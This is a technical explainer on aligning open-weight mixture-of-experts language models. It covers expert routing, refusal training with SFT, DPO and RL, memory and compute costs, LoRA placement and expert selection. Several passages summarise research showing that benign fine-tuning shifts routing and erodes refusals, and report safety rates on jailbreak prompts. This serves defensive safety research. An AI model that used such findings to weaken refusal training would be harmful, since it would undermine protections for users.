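# Alignment fine-tuning of open-weight mixture-of-experts language models: routing stability, cost and safety

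## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what alignment fine-tuning changes

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only a small part of its parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step that gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network that then processes each token separately. In a dense model, the whole feed-forward network runs for every token. An MoE layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore add parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trace the MoE layer to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful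 Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. Many of the largest open-weight models of 2026 (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and change) use this design.

After pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, alignment fine-tuning trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This changes what the network computes in a dense model, and in an MoE model it can also change which experts do the computing. Most of the problems specific to fine-tuning MoE models come from these changes in expert selection.

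### From router scores to output

A token arrives at an MoE layer as a vector $x$, the hidden state that the earlier layers have built up for it. The router holds one weight vector $w_i$ for each of the layer's $N$ experts and computes a score for each, $s_i = w_i \cdot x$. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-$k$ routing) and converts their scores into positive weights $g_i$. Each of these experts processes $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

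$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. *MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for safety training of MoE models, uses this form of the layer. The remaining $N-k$ experts are not run for this token but still take up memory. Developers therefore publish two sizes: total parameters, which a machine must store, and active parameters, which are used for any one token. Active parameters make up a larger share of the total than $k/N$ because the attention layers run for every token. OLMoE, a small research model, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer (12.5%) but 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters (19%).

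Models differ in how they compute $g_i$. Kim and colleagues' formula applies a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) to the scores of all $N$ experts before selection, so the selected experts' weights sum to less than one. Other models apply the softmax only to the $k$ selected experts, so their weights sum to one. DeepSeek-AI (2026) replaced the sigmoid of its previous generation with the square root of a softplus in *DeepSeek-V4*. All of these functions increase with the score, so the choice of function affects the experts' weights but not their ranking.

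Suppose a layer has four experts and $k=2$, and the router scores them 2.0, 1.5, 1.45 and 0.1 for some token. The router selects experts 1 and 2, and a softmax over their scores gives weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the output is $0.62\,E_1(x) + 0.38\,E_2(x)$. If the third score rises by 0.1 to 1.55, the router selects experts 1 and 3 instead, with weights of 0.61 and 0.39. The weights barely change, but a different expert now supplies almost two fifths of the output. If the outputs of experts 1, 2 and 3 in one coordinate were 1, 2 and −1, the layer's output in that coordinate would fall from 1.38 to 0.22.

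If the third score had risen by only 0.04, to 1.49, the output would not have changed, because an expert outside the top two contributes nothing, however close its score. As the third score rises, the output stays constant up to the tie and then jumps by $0.38\,(E_3(x) - E_2(x))$, no matter how small the change that breaks the tie. A dense feed-forward network has no such jump, because a small enough change in its input or weights always produces a small change in its output.

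The effect of a swap depends on the experts involved. If experts 2 and 3 compute nearly the same thing for this token, the swap is harmless. A larger $k$ also reduces the effect of each swap, because when the weights sum to one, the lowest-ranked of the $k$ chosen experts cannot have a weight above $1/k$. But it creates more places for a swap to occur. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 16 experts per token and 93 layers, one of them dense, so the model makes 1,472 expert selections per token. OLMoE makes 128, with 8 experts per token in each of its 16 layers.

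Since $s_i = w_i \cdot x$, training can change a score by changing the router's own weights $w_i$ or by changing an earlier layer, which changes $x$. Routing can therefore change even if the router is frozen. Rounding differences between two programs that run identical weights can also change which experts are selected when scores are nearly tied, which becomes a serious problem in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI describes an exception in the first several layers of DeepSeek-V4, where a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts, so fine-tuning cannot change the choice.

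The selection step also limits what training can learn from a token. Only the experts that ran receive an update. The router does receive one, but through the weights $g_i$. In the example above, the effect of expert 1's score on the output is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_1} = g_1 g_2\,\bigl(E_1(x) - E_2(x)\bigr)$$

so the training signal compares expert 1 with expert 2. It holds no information on whether expert 3 would have done better, since expert 3 never processed the token. A swap can thus come about as a side effect of updates that took no account of what the incoming expert would compute.

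### Shared experts and load balancing

Many recent models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks. The layer's output becomes

$$y = \sum_{s=1}^{S} E^{\text{shared}}_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) explains that without shared experts, several routed experts would each have to store the same common knowledge. Its version of the formula simplifies the routing weights to 0 or 1. The paper finds shared experts in the DeepSeek line from V2 to V4, Qwen3.5, several GLM-4 releases, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b have none, according to the specifications listed by Kim and colleagues, so a safety method that works through shared experts cannot be applied to those three. In the four-expert example, a shared expert's contribution would have stayed the same through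 the swap.

Left to itself, a router tends to collapse onto a few favourites. An expert with slightly higher scores gets more tokens, learns more from them, and earns higher scores still. This wastes the other experts, and it also wastes hardware, because large models spread their experts over many chips and an overloaded chip keeps the rest waiting. The usual remedy in pretraining is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective:

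$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of expert assignments in a batch that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. With four experts in perfect balance every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the loss equals $\alpha$. If two of the four take all the tokens equally, it is $2\alpha$. The gradient flows through $P_i$ and pushes down the scores of the busiest experts.

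That push competes with the main objective, and some developers now avoid most of it. DeepSeek-AI uses an "auxiliary-loss-free" strategy, which adds an adjustable offset to each expert's score, used only to select experts. The offset falls when an expert has too many tokens. DeepSeek-AI also keeps a small balance loss within individual sequences to prevent extreme imbalance.

Whichever balancing method a model uses, developers have to choose whether to keep it during fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning set covers a single subject, a few experts may be best suited to most of its tokens. Keeping the balancing term then pushes some tokens to less suitable experts, but dropping it removes the safeguard against routing collapse.

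### What refusals are, and how SFT, DPO and RL train them

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion. The model learns to give high probability to declining words after a harmful request. No part of the architecture is reserved for this, and the experts that process the request and the answer help produce those words. Experiments are needed to show which experts matter most. Developers train refusals by collecting harmful requests and demonstrating or rewarding answers that decline them. They usually mix in harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals will start to refuse harmless requests too.

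**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** shows the model example answers and raises their probability. For a request $q$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. To teach refusal, the example answer is a refusal. Each token updates the experts it passed through and, if the router is trainable, the scores of those experts. Routing can move even when the router is fixed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three small MoE models on 5,500 samples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and measured how the models then routed harmful requests. The routing moved away from that of the original model as training went on, and unsafe answers became more frequent. Their settings use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices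 added to them, and they placed those matrices on the attention projections alone. The router's weights stayed as they were and the hidden states shifted underneath them. Drift and unsafe answers both grew with the number of training steps, so the correlation between them does not prove that one caused the other.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** works from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). For a harmful request the refusal is the preferred answer and the compliant one the rejected. The loss is

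$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to the gap. Training widens the gap between the two answers relative to where it stood at the start. In an MoE model the two answers may run through different experts, so one pair can strengthen a path for the refusal and weaken another for the compliant answer. The frozen copy also does its own routing. Once the trained model sends a token elsewhere, the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ compares the outputs of different sets of experts. Meng and colleagues restrict DPO to LoRA matrices on the shared experts, 0.06% to 0.25% of all parameters in their four models, so that every token of both answers passes through the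 part in training and the router's weights stay untouched.

**Reinforcement learning (RL)** has no example answers. The model writes its own, called rollouts, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to one request, and the advantage of answer $j$ is its reward relative to the group:

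$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable. If all four refuse equally well, they get the same reward and the group provides no training signal. The updates change the experts that processed the model's own text, and also the router if it is trainable. Because the model that wrote an answer is always slightly out of date by the time the answer is used for training, RL corrects each update by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the token or answer under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated it. This ratio can be far off if the router chooses different experts in training than it did in generation, which is largely why RL on MoE models has been unstable.

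Developers combine these methods. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI trained a separate model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using SFT and then GRPO. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them on text that the single model had generated. DeepSeek-AI calls the separate models "experts", but they are unrelated to the experts inside an MoE layer.

For *MESA*, Sun and colleagues ran the methods as baselines on the same MoE models, all with safety data. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SFT raised the rate of safe answers on one set of jailbreak prompts (disguised harmful requests) from 43.4% to 77.7%. The set is called WildJB in the paper's table and Strata in its text. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 56% to 16%. Stair-DPO, a DPO-based method, reached 83.6% on the jailbreak set and lowered GSM8K accuracy as much as SFT did. GRPO changed both scores only slightly,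 to 44.1% safe answers and 59% on GSM8K.

The methods ranked differently on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. GRPO raised the share of safe answers from 75.3% to 94.4% with almost no loss in mathematics, while SFT raised it to 95.0% but lowered the GSM8K score from 97% to 66%.

Sun and colleagues attribute such losses to training that overwrites specialised experts and disturbs the router. That may be right, but these figures measure answers, not routing, and the comparison includes no dense model. A dense model trained hard on the same safety data might also get worse at arithmetic. The figures show only that the choice of method mattered a great deal for these two models and that the methods ranked differently on each.

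### The models in use and the models in the experiments

The open-weight MoE models of late 2026 are very large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters according to DeepSeek-AI's paper, and an August version has 1.65 trillion according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 4 November, has 2.8 trillion, the same as Kimi K3, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Mistral Large 4 has about one trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). In July, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape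 with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

The table lists four current models, then four that researchers have used in safety experiments. Dashes mark missing figures. The expert counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from ApX, a third-party site, and may be unreliable, because the same page mistakenly gives the model's active parameter count, 49 billion, as the total of all expert parameters.

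| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Shared experts per layer | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 2 | 16 | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 1 | 6 | DeepSeek-AI; ApX |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | – | – | – | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | – | – | – | DeepSeek-AI |
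| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 0 | 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 0 | 4 | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 2 | 6 | Kim and colleagues |
| OLMoE | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 64 | 0 | 8 | Kim and colleagues |

Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B and 400 times as many as OLMoE. It is also much sparser, with each token using 1.8% of the routed experts in a layer, against 12.5% in OLMoE. If routing were perfectly even, one pass through a fine-tuning set of 100,000 tokens would send 12,500 tokens to each OLMoE expert and about 1,800 to each Kimi K3 expert. A recipe that works on OLMoE may therefore barely change many of Kimi K3's experts. The largest model that Kim and colleagues tested, Mixtral-8x22B, has 141 billion parameters, a twentieth of Kimi K3's total,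 and they ran it in a compressed 4-bit form. Meng and colleagues worked with models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

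## Choosing which parameters to train, and what it costs

Fine-tuning an MoE model takes about as much computation per token as fine-tuning a small dense model, but as much memory as fine-tuning a large one. This is because computation depends on the active parameters, while memory depends on the total parameters. Memory therefore usually limits the choice of parameters to train.

### Memory and computation

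Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters. In a 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take 61 GB. Full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter, also stores a gradient for each one. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores running averages of that gradient and of its square. A common setup uses 16 bits each for the weight and the gradient, and 32 bits each for a second copy of the weight and the two averages. That is 16 bytes per parameter, or 488 GB, which requires at least seven 80 GB GPUs. A dense model with 3.3 billion parameters would need 53 GB. Both figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for each token.

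The computation is much closer to that of the small dense model. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one multiply-add per weight in the forward pass through a single weight matrix. The backward pass takes two, one to carry the error signal back to the matrix's input and one to compute the weight's gradient. A multiply-add is two operations, so training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6 × 3.3 billion, or 2.0 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need 1.8 × 10¹¹, nine times as many. Both figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which can add a lot of computation for long texts.

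*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the low active parameter count as a reason that fine-tuning such models is feasible on standard GPUs. A low active count does reduce computation, but the 488 GB depends on the total count, and training fewer parameters is the only way to reduce it.

LoRA does this, because its frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser state. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, it trains one matrix of size $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ and another of size $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. The number of trainable parameters is

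$$r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B as having 48 layers with 128 experts each, a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and experts that are 768 wide. Each expert has three matrices, so there are 18,432 expert matrices. At rank 16, each matrix gets 16 × (2,048 + 768) = 45,056 trainable parameters, for a total of 830 million. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take 13 GB on top of the 61 GB of frozen weights.

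The same dimensions put 29.0 billion parameters in the experts, 0.9 billion in the attention projections and only 12.6 million in all 48 routers together. The table applies the arithmetic to the main options, again excluding activations.

| What is trained in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Trainable parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 30.5 billion | 488 GB |
| 13 of the 128 experts in each layer, without LoRA | 2.9 billion | 102 GB |
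| LoRA on every expert, rank 16 | 830 million | 74 GB |
| LoRA on a quarter of the experts, rank 16 | 208 million | 64 GB |
| LoRA on every expert, rank 2 | 104 million | 63 GB |
| LoRA on attention only, rank 16 | 13 million | 61 GB |
| Routers only, without LoRA | 13 million | 61 GB |

Using LoRA on every expert cuts memory use more than sixfold. Computation falls by only about a third, because the forward pass and the error signal still run through the frozen weights. Once the experts are frozen, shrinking the adapters further saves little memory, since the frozen weights take up nearly all of what remains.

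DPO also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, which takes another 61 GB if all parameters are being trained. With LoRA, the frozen weights already in memory can serve as that copy, because switching off the adapters restores the starting model. RL also has to generate rollouts. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as generating text from the same model, while LoRA fits on a layout only slightly larger than the one used for generation.

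### LoRA on attention or on the experts

Applying LoRA only to the attention projections is simple because it needs no special support for experts. Every token also trains every adapter, whereas an adapter on one of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts trains on only a sixteenth of the tokens on average. But attention-only LoRA does not keep routing fixed, because the drift Kim and colleagues measured arose under this setup.

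Attention-only LoRA also learns less. Thinking Machines compared placements on a dense model, Llama-3.1-8B, and an MoE model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. On both, LoRA on attention alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward or MoE layers, so the weakness is not specific to MoE models. Adding attention to the feed-forward or MoE layers brought no further gain. The number of parameters does not explain the gap, because on the dense model attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward LoRA at rank 128, which had about as many parameters.

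Li and colleagues found the same order on three MoE models: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained each one on mathematics and on intent classification (sorting a user's request into a category), with three random seeds per setting. With similar numbers of trainable parameters, attention-only LoRA averaged 61.7% on the two tasks and what they call "expert-only" adaptation averaged 68.6%. Attention-only training also lowered scores by 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and 7.9 on IFEval (following instructions), compared with 3.3 and 3.6 points for expert-only training. Splitting the trainable parameters between attention and experts gave an average of 67.0% on the two tasks, with losses of only 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.0 on IFEval.

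The label "expert-only" is misleading, though, because in this comparison Li and colleagues left the experts' weights unchanged and added one low-rank branch beside each MoE layer. Every token passes through this branch, so it works more like a small shared expert than like LoRA on each routed expert.

A separate experiment, with a small adapter on the router in every setting, did change the experts' own matrices. Rank-1 changes to every expert scored 68.5% on the tasks, rank-2 changes scored 69.1%, and the single branch scored 68.4%, differences too small to matter much. Attaching a separate rank-2 branch to each expert scored lowest, at 64.7%. Changing the experts' own matrices at rank 1 had a clearer advantage in preserving the model's other abilities. MMLU-Pro rose by 0.8 points and IFEval fell by 1.4, whereas with the single branch they fell by 0.5 and 3.7.

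It may seem odd that rank 1 is enough. The explanation that Li and colleagues offer starts from how an expert computes its output:

$$f(x) = D\,[\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux]$$

$G$, $U$ and $D$ are the expert's three matrices, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-1 update adds $ab^\top$ to $U$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors, and changes the output by

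$$(b^\top x)\; D\,[a \odot \sigma(Gx)]$$

This change can point in a different direction for each token because $\sigma(Gx)$ varies with the token, whereas a rank-1 branch beside the expert can only push the output along one fixed line. On artificial inputs to the trained Qwen3 models, the rank-1 updates spread their effect over the equivalent of 64 to 69 directions per layer, compared with about 16 for the branches attached to each expert. This difference is consistent with their scores but cannot fully explain them, because the single branch beside the layer covered only 21 to 25 directions and scored as well on the tasks as the rank-1 updates.

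Thinking Machines set the rank for each expert by dividing the total rank by the number of active experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has eight active experts, so a total rank of 16 means rank 2 on each expert, which gives 104 million trainable parameters instead of the 830 million at rank 16 per expert. The stated aim is to keep the ratio of LoRA parameters to original parameters the same in MoE layers as elsewhere. In this model, however, the adapters would have 0.36% as many parameters as the experts, compared with 1.5% for rank 16 on attention. Still, Li and colleagues' good results at ranks 1 and 2 suggest that the rule does not set the rank too low.

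A rough capacity estimate supports the same conclusion. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising a typical training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. On those figures, 104 million parameters could hold a set of about 200 million tokens. In an MoE model this capacity is split among experts, so if routing is uneven, the adapters on the busiest experts may fill up long before the total capacity is used.

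RL should need even less capacity, since a rollout scored with a single reward carries only about one bit of information. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in RL even at rank 1, but those RL experiments used dense models. The result is less certain to hold for MoE models, because the choice of experts can change during training.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate will probably underestimate LoRA. In some experiments, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. This is awkward for MoE models, because a large batch is the obvious way to give each expert enough tokens per update.

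### Training only selected experts

Applying LoRA to every expert adds trainable parameters to some experts that the training data hardly uses. DeepSeek's Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning (ESFT) avoids this by training only the experts most relevant to a task and freezing everything else, including the router. Wang, Chen and colleagues developed ESFT in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) after finding that most of each task's tokens went to a small set of experts and that these sets hardly overlapped between tasks.

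ESFT starts by running 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens from the training set through the model. It scores each expert by either its average routing weight or its share of all selections in its layer. In each layer, it then picks the highest-scoring experts until their scores add up to a threshold, which was 20% for the second score. Reaching 20% would take 13 of 64 experts if routing were perfectly even, but only two if the most popular experts received 12% and 9% of the selections. During training, tokens can still go to any expert, but only the chosen experts change.

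Wang and colleagues tested ESFT on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with mathematics, code and four specialised tasks, such as legal judgment prediction and translation from Cherokee. ESFT selected an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task. Full fine-tuning raised the average task score from 33.6 to 51.0, compared with 49.4 and 50.2 for the two versions of ESFT and 44.9 for LoRA at rank 8. On general tests, the starting model scored 62.4. After training, the two ESFT versions scored 61.5 and 60.6, compared with 58.8 for full fine-tuning and 59.1 for LoRA. Choosing experts at random lowered ESFT's average task score by 2.8 or 4.4 points, depending on the version.

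The poor result for LoRA seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized training sets. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates, and on mathematics they also tried ranks up to 512, but LoRA still did worse than ESFT. Part of the difference may arise because Thinking Machines measured how well the model predicted text, while Wang and colleagues scored its answers to tasks. The models and data also differed, so the disagreement is unresolved.

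Wang and colleagues also varied which parts of the model to train:

| What was trained in DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Trainable parameters | Task score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Selected experts, shared experts and all non-expert parameters | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Selected and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Selected experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
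| Shared experts and all non-expert parameters | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Shared experts | 450 million | 47.4 | 61.2 |

By the same arithmetic as before, training only the selected experts cuts the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state from about 251 GB to 51 GB. Wang and colleagues' runs with this method took about 20 minutes on average, compared with 28.5 for full fine-tuning and 16.5 for LoRA. The trained parameters took up about 3 GB of storage, compared with 29 GB for full fine-tuning.

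Selection can also be combined with LoRA. *HELLoRA* (2026) counts how often each expert runs during a short warm-up on a tenth of the training data, then places adapters on attention, the router and only the most-used experts in each layer. It argues that a rarely used expert learns from a few unrepresentative tokens, so its updates are mostly noise. Even adapting randomly chosen experts worked slightly better than adapting all of them, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from changing less of the model.

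*MoE-Sieve* (2026) reports that LoRA on the most-used quarter of the experts was equivalent to LoRA on all of them, within two percentage points, in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, the smaller set scored slightly higher, but results varied too much between seeds to establish equivalence. Training only the selected experts cut the number of trainable parameters by 70% to 73%. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B at rank 16, keeping a quarter of the expert adapters would reduce memory only from 74 GB to 64 GB.

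For alignment, how often experts are used may be a poor guide to which ones to train. ESFT's tasks are narrow, and their tokens go to few experts. Harmful requests cover many subjects, such as chemistry, fraud and malware, so the tokens in a refusal dataset are likely to go to more experts. Refusals may also depend on experts other than the ones these tokens use most. None of the scores above measures refusals, so an alignment team would have to test the selection on its own data.

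### Shared experts and the router

Training the shared experts avoids having to choose among the routed experts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, this changed 3% of the parameters and achieved about four fifths of the task gain from full fine-tuning. Each shared expert learns from every token, so this option suits alignment data that covers many subjects. It also requires training few parameters; Meng and colleagues' LoRA adapters have only 20 to 36 million. However, some models have no shared experts, and in those that do, any mistake in training them affects every token.

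Cost is no reason to freeze the router, because router adapters are small. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that rank-8 LoRA on the routers of Mixtral-8x7B trains 0.0022% of the parameters, compared with 0.26% for LoRA on all modules. The reason to freeze the router is stability, and training it seems to bring a small gain at best. In Li and colleagues' comparison of adapter placements, the score was 68.6% with adapters on the experts alone and 68.1% with a router adapter added.

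### Models released in 4-bit form

Some developers release their weights in a 4-bit format to save memory, as OpenAI did for the experts of gpt-oss-20b. Such formats store each weight as one of at most 16 levels, with a scale factor shared by a small block of weights. This works for generating text but not for ordinary training, because a single update is usually much smaller than the gap between two levels. If the levels are 0.01 apart, rounding would erase an update of 0.0001 every time.

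Full fine-tuning therefore begins by multiplying each level by its scale factor and storing the result in 16 bits. This takes four times the memory, ignoring the scale factors, and does not recover the precision lost in the original rounding. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would grow from 1.4 TB to 5.6 TB. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need about 45 TB of memory before activations, which would fill 560 GPUs with 80 GB each.

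QLoRA keeps the frozen weights in 4 bits, expands them to 16 bits only while computing with them, and trains LoRA matrices in higher precision. This shrinks the frozen weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 61 GB to about 15 GB plus scale factors. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls QLoRA the de facto standard for efficient fine-tuning and uses it on MoE models. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* also keeps the original weights frozen in 4 bits in its Mixtral experiments.

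Rounding is a problem again if the developer wants to publish a single 4-bit model, because merging the adapters into the weights and rounding again can erase or exaggerate small changes. Publishing the adapters separately preserves the trained changes but adds a little computation whenever the model runs. In either case, the released version is the one to test for safety, since quantisation can affect refusals.

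### Spreading the experts over many GPUs

Operation counts give only a lower limit on training time. Wang and colleagues trained on up to 66 million tokens per task with 16 A100 GPUs. If their full fine-tuning runs used all 66 million tokens and all 16 GPUs, each GPU averaged about 34 trillion operations per second, roughly a ninth of its rated peak.

Part of the time can go on moving tokens and waiting. When a model is too large for one GPU, developers often use expert parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the experts in every layer. A GPU sends each of its tokens to the GPUs that hold the selected experts and then collects the results. The layer is finished only when the busiest GPU is, so its time is approximately

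$$T = \max_g T_g^{\text{compute}} + \max_g T_g^{\text{communicate}}$$

where $g$ runs over the GPUs. Suppose 16 GPUs hold eight experts each and one of them receives one and a half times the average number of tokens. The layer's computation then takes one and a half times as long as it would with even routing, and the other 15 GPUs stand idle for part of it. Using more GPUs makes this worse, because each one holds fewer experts and busy and quiet experts are less likely to even out.

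According to *ReLibra* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), RL is especially prone to such imbalance because it usually concentrates on narrow subjects and developers tend to switch off the balancing measures used in pretraining. In most of the paper's measurements, more than half of the busiest experts changed from one micro-batch (a part of a batch that the GPUs process together) to the next. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, imbalance made the forward pass through one layer take up to 1.4 times as long as with even routing. In one micro-batch, a lightly loaded GPU spent 31% of the layer's time waiting for others.

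Earlier systems place experts according to recent demand, which is a poor guide when demand changes this quickly. ReLibra uses information that only RL provides. The model has already processed the same tokens during the rollout, so ReLibra can record which experts they used and plan for that exact demand. It relies on routing replay, which developers also use to stabilise RL, to make the training pass repeat those choices.

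The plan has two parts because links between GPUs in the same server are much faster than links between servers. Before each training batch, ReLibra redistributes the experts across all the GPUs. It starts by putting the busiest experts on the least loaded GPUs, then tries swapping random pairs and keeps the best arrangement it finds. For each micro-batch, it also copies overloaded experts to other GPUs in the same server, divides their tokens between the copies, and then sums the gradients. The copies share a small buffer that each layer reuses, which adds at most 1.6% to the memory for parameters.

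Jin and colleagues tested ReLibra on three models with 30 to 235 billion parameters. The training stage ran 1.21 to 1.58 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, and reached 90% to 94% of the speed of perfectly even routing. On Qwen3-235B-A22B, redistributing the experts raised throughput by 12% on reasoning data and 15% on a mixture of subjects. Adding the copies brought the total gains to 46% and 39%.

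These speed-ups do not apply to generating rollouts, so if training takes half of an RL iteration, making it 1.58 times as fast shortens the whole iteration by 18%. The remedy also matters mainly to teams that spread experts over many GPUs. Jin and colleagues used 64 GPUs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas Li and colleagues trained adapters on its base version with four. Each of those four GPUs held a full copy of the weights, so this setup did not need to send tokens to experts on other GPUs.

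## Supervised and preference fine-tuning without upsetting the router

A fine-tuning set that is large enough for a dense model can be too small for an MoE model, because each token trains only a few experts. In a model with 128 experts per layer and top-8 routing, each expert processes a sixteenth of the tokens on average. If the set has 2.2 million tokens (for example, 5,500 examples of 400 tokens each), that is about 137,500 tokens per epoch (one pass through the data). A dense model would train every weight on all 2.2 million. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4.7 million parameters, so full fine-tuning would adjust about 34 parameters for every token the expert processes.

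Those are averages, and routing is rarely even. An expert with a tenth of the average share would see only 13,750 tokens. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely used experts get too little gradient signal. Adam can make this worse because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so an expert with a few unrepresentative tokens can move about as far as a busy one. Extra epochs do not solve the problem because they repeat the same tokens.

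### Overfitting, batch size and learning rate

An early study, *ST-MoE* (2022), compared an MoE model with a dense model that had the same amount of pretraining and used roughly the same computation per token. On a language task with 250 training examples, the MoE model fitted the training set faster but did worse on held-out examples. On a task with 138,000 examples, it again learned faster, but it beat the dense model on held-out examples by several points. This is one of the few matched comparisons with a dense model, and it suggests that MoE models overfit small datasets more easily than dense models do.

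On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the MoE model also did better with smaller batches and higher learning rates, while the dense model did better with nearly the opposite settings. *ST-MoE* suggests that the extra noise from smaller batches and higher learning rates reduces overfitting. But a smaller batch gives each expert fewer tokens per update. With 128 experts and top-8 routing, a batch of 32 answers of 400 tokens each gives an average expert 800 tokens, and an expert with a tenth of the average share only 80. The *ST-MoE* models had experts in only every fourth feed-forward layer, so the result may not hold for current models.

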